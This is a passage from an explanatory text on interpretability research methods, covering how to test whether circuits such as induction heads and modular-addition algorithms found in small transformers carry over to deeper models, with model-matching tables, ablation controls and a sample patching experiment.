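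Modular addition is an older example. The trigonometric method described earlier is known as the clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that instead average the two points on the circle and use the direction of the result. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the points at 270° and 150° average to a point at 210°, half the full sum of 420°. For 8 + 2, the points lie opposite each other and average to the centre, which has no direction. Unlike a clock network, a network of this kind has to rely on other frequencies for such sums.

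Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, which combines several pieces of partial information to identify a number. For instance, 10 is the only number on a 12-hour clock that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Whether the algorithm is "the same" therefore depends on how much detail the claim includes, and a researcher should settle the level of detail before looking at the deeper model.

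### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might match:

| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | what the components do | both have heads that copy repeated text |
| Development | when the components form | the heads appear after 2 billion tokens |
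| Position | where the components are | the heads are halfway up the stack |
| Relation | how the components interact | the heads read what an earlier head wrote |
| Configuration | the geometry of weights or activations | the heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott regards only a match in function as strictly necessary. A match on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and a mismatch can help show how the models differ.

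To try out the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token, which form the first half of the usual induction circuit. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds, and examined 16 checkpoints per run. In each model he measured the largest share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token, averaged over sentences from English stories.

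The heads appeared at a very consistent point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their position varied even more between models of different sizes.

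This is encouraging for claims about the course of training, but the heads are among the simplest in a language model and all the runs used the same data. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The models also differed in width as well as depth, since the 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers of width 768 and the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of width 1,024.

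The layers that contain a circuit's heads can vary even when only the random seed changes. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained an eight-layer model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one run, the heads he identified were all in the first layer, and in the other five they were in the last three layers. But the two sets of heads he compared most closely were not fully separate circuits. Removing the heads identified in the first run from a second run's model lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing that model's own heads did.

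Different lists of heads are therefore weak evidence that the circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that automated searches can find circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable.

### The steps of a test

A test of transfer can follow eight steps:

1. State the claim and its kind. "Deeper models also do gradient descent" could refer to matching predictions, to an algorithm or to particular heads, and each needs different evidence.
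2. Derive a prediction that a rival account denies. Correct sums cannot separate the two addition algorithms, but confidence on sums like 8 + 2 can.
3. Fix the metric. Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference gave opposite answers about induction heads.
4. Build a ladder of depths, starting with the original minimal model. Add softmax, feedforward blocks and natural text in separate steps, so that a failure has one likely cause.
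5. Match the models in width, parameters or some other quantity, and preferably in more than one way.
6. Train several seeds of each model.
7. Intervene on the proposed mechanism, and do the same to randomly chosen components.
8. Write down in advance which result would count as failure.

The last step matters because almost any result can look like partial transfer afterwards. If a deep model has weaker induction heads than expected, a supporter of the claim can argue that other heads do part of the same computation, and a critic can argue that the mechanism has changed.

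### Matching models of different depth

A standard layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters. The query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block contribute $4d^2$. The two matrices of the feedforward block contribute $8d^2$, because its hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream. One layer of width 1,024, four layers of width 512 and sixteen layers of width 256 all have about 12.6 million parameters. The table compares matching models by parameter count with two other ways of matching them. Its last column gives width times depth, a rough measure of how much information attention can bring to a token.

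| Held constant | Width with 1, 4 and 16 layers | Parameters in millions | Numbers attention can bring to a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,024 / 512 / 256 | 12.6 / 12.6 / 12.6 | 1,024 / 2,048 / 4,096 |
| Width | 512 / 512 / 512 | 3.1 / 12.6 / 50.3 | 512 / 2,048 / 8,192 |
| Communication | 1,024 / 256 / 64 | 12.6 / 3.1 / 0.8 | 1,024 / 1,024 / 1,024 |

If both models have the same number of parameters, the 16-layer model's residual stream is a quarter as wide as the one-layer model's. With heads of the usual 64 dimensions, it also has four heads per layer instead of 16. A circuit that needs six heads in the same layer could fail in the deeper model for this reason alone. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore describes depth sweeps at a fixed parameter count as comparisons between complete configurations.

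The table also leaves out the vectors for the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, they add 51.2 million parameters at width 1,024 but only 12.8 million at width 256. Matching total parameters instead would give quite different widths.

When prompts are short, matching computation gives nearly the same models as matching parameters, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication per token. Comparing tokens with one another adds multiplications per token in proportion to the prompt's length and the model's width and depth. The 16-layer model in the first row needs about 1.2 times as many multiplications as the one-layer model for prompts of 1,024 tokens, and 2.7 times as many for prompts of 16,384 tokens.

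Raj and Reddy's fixed communication budget belongs to the third row. It suits tests of whether layers use information in sequence, but it gives the 16-layer model here a sixteenth of the parameters.

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) kept both the parameter count and the width constant as they added layers. They did this by shrinking the feedforward blocks and leaving the attention blocks unchanged. With a width of 512 and 12.6 million parameters, the hidden layer of each feedforward block would have 11,264 units in a one-layer model, 2,048 in a four-layer model and 512 in an eight-layer model. At 12 layers, the attention blocks alone would use all 12.6 million parameters.

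They trained language models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, five times each. The best depths were 5, 12 and 24 layers. One-layer models had 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the perplexity of the best model of their size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a ratio of 1.99 is a difference of 0.69 nats in loss. Adding a second layer improved performance dramatically, and later layers helped much less. Performance got worse once the hidden layer was narrower than the residual stream, which in the example above happens beyond eight layers.

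Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models handle new combinations of familiar words better only because they are better language models. They fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the deep models, chosen to match the perplexity of a shallow one. The deeper models still generalised better. Petty and colleagues did not measure in-context learning, but the same kind of matching would work for it.

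A newer sweep shows that the best depth depends on the architecture. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares models with 16 to 64 layers at 374 and 778 million parameters. The standard transformer did best with 24 layers at both sizes. With 64 layers, its loss was 0.076 higher at the smaller size and 0.035 higher at the larger. The paper's proposed looped design did best with 24 layers at the smaller size and 48 at the larger.

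The deep model has more parameters than the one-layer model when width is held fixed, and fewer when communication is held fixed. If a finding fails in both comparisons, the difference in size is unlikely to be the cause. Matching the models matters less when a finding holds, because seeing the same circuit in two very different configurations is stronger evidence of transfer than seeing it in two similar ones.

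### Tuning, seeds and controls

Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with hundreds of random combinations of hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If every model on the ladder uses the learning rate that suits the largest, the smallest may fail only because that rate doesn't suit it.

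Tuning matters most for claims about numerical laws. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Laws fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss well for models about ten times as large, but independent fits disagreed widely for even larger models. The search is practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

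The models being compared should all use the same type of attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that circuits occupy only one or two heads in models whose heads share keys and values in groups, but tens to hundreds in models where every head has its own. A researcher who compared a small model of one type with a large model of the other could mistake this difference for an effect of size.

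Results from a single seed can also be misleading. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one extra run reached similar accuracy on matching distant brackets but relied on the first attention layer instead of the second. If a study had included only that deep model, its reliance on a different layer would have looked like an effect of depth.

Xu uses two controls for interventions. One removes the same number of random heads from the same layers, and the other removes every head in those layers to show the largest possible effect. In the fully trained model from his first seed, removing the four heads he identified lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. Accuracy was 85% after removing four other heads and 13% after removing all 16. Removing random heads can also lower accuracy. In a language model with 124 million parameters, it lowered accuracy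 on a copying test from 16.1% to 10.6%, while removing the chosen heads lowered it to 0.85%. Xu recommends at least five random draws when the random control has a large effect. If some heads have a second role, ablation with exclusion can help separate the two roles.

### A sample design

Two-layer attention-only models copy with a circuit that stores each token's predecessor. A test of the claim that deeper models use the same circuit must distinguish it from the version that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, which instead passes on the position of the current token's last occurrence. An ordinary induction score cannot distinguish them because both versions produce the same attention pattern.

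A test of transfer can use paired prompts. In the first prompt below, A comes before B, and in the second it comes before D. The dots stand for random tokens that are the same in both.

| Prompt | Tokens | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B … C D … A | B |
| 2 | C B … A D … A | D |

The researcher runs the model on prompt 1 and replaces either the keys or the queries of its induction heads with those from prompt 2. If the model stores predecessors, the difference between the prompts is in the keys at B and D, while the last query contains only A in both cases. If the model passes on positions, the difference is in the last query, and the keys at B and D contain the same positions in both prompts. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions:

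| Replaced in prompt 1 | Answer if the model stores predecessors | Answer if the model passes on positions |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at B and D | changes to D | stays B |
| Query at the last A | stays B | changes to D |

The metric is the share of the difference between the prompts that a replacement reproduces:

$$s = \frac{m_1 - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_1 - m_2}$$

Here $m$ is the log-probability of B minus that of D. If $m$ is 4 for prompt 1, −4 for prompt 2 and −2 after the replacement, then $s$ is 6/8, or 75%.

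Six configurations, each tuned separately and then trained from five seeds on the same text, make 30 final runs:

| Layers | Width | Feedforward blocks | Parameters in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | no | 2.1 |
| 2 | 512 | yes | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1,024 | yes | 25.2 |
| 8 | 512 | yes | 25.2 |
| 32 | 512 | yes | 100.7 |
| 32 | 256 | yes | 25.2 |

The first two rows show the effect of adding feedforward blocks without changing depth. The later rows include two series of models of different depths, one with a fixed width of 512 and the other with a fixed size of 25.2 million parameters. The eight-layer model belongs to both. All the models should add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Otherwise the earlier head would have no position to copy, which would put the rival circuit at a disadvantage.

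The researcher selects induction heads using separate random sequences. The researcher then applies the test when a model first copies with 90% accuracy and again at the end of training, since the mechanism may change in between. As a first control, the researcher makes the same replacements in five random sets of heads from the same layers. As a second, the researcher replaces the induction heads' values with values from a prompt that has different filler tokens but the same answer.

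The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they must be fixed before training. The result counts as evidence for transfer if, at the end of training, replacing the keys reproduces at least 50% of the difference, replacing the queries reproduces at most 20%, and each control reproduces at most 10%. This must hold in at least four of five seeds for every model with 8 or 32 layers.

The result counts against transfer if the two-layer models show this pattern but both 32-layer configurations show the reverse, again in at least four of five seeds and with at least 90% copying accuracy. Neither low width nor a larger parameter count alone could then explain the change. The claim about behaviour would stand, because the deeper models would still copy accurately.

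Other outcomes would not show whether depth matters. If the two-layer attention-only models fail, the test is faulty or the starting claim is wrong. If only the narrow 32-layer model departs from the pattern, the cause may be its width. If results differ across seeds, chance affects them too much for five runs to be enough. If neither replacement has much effect in a model that copies well, the selected heads may be the wrong ones. The researcher can check this by replacing the keys at B and D in every head.
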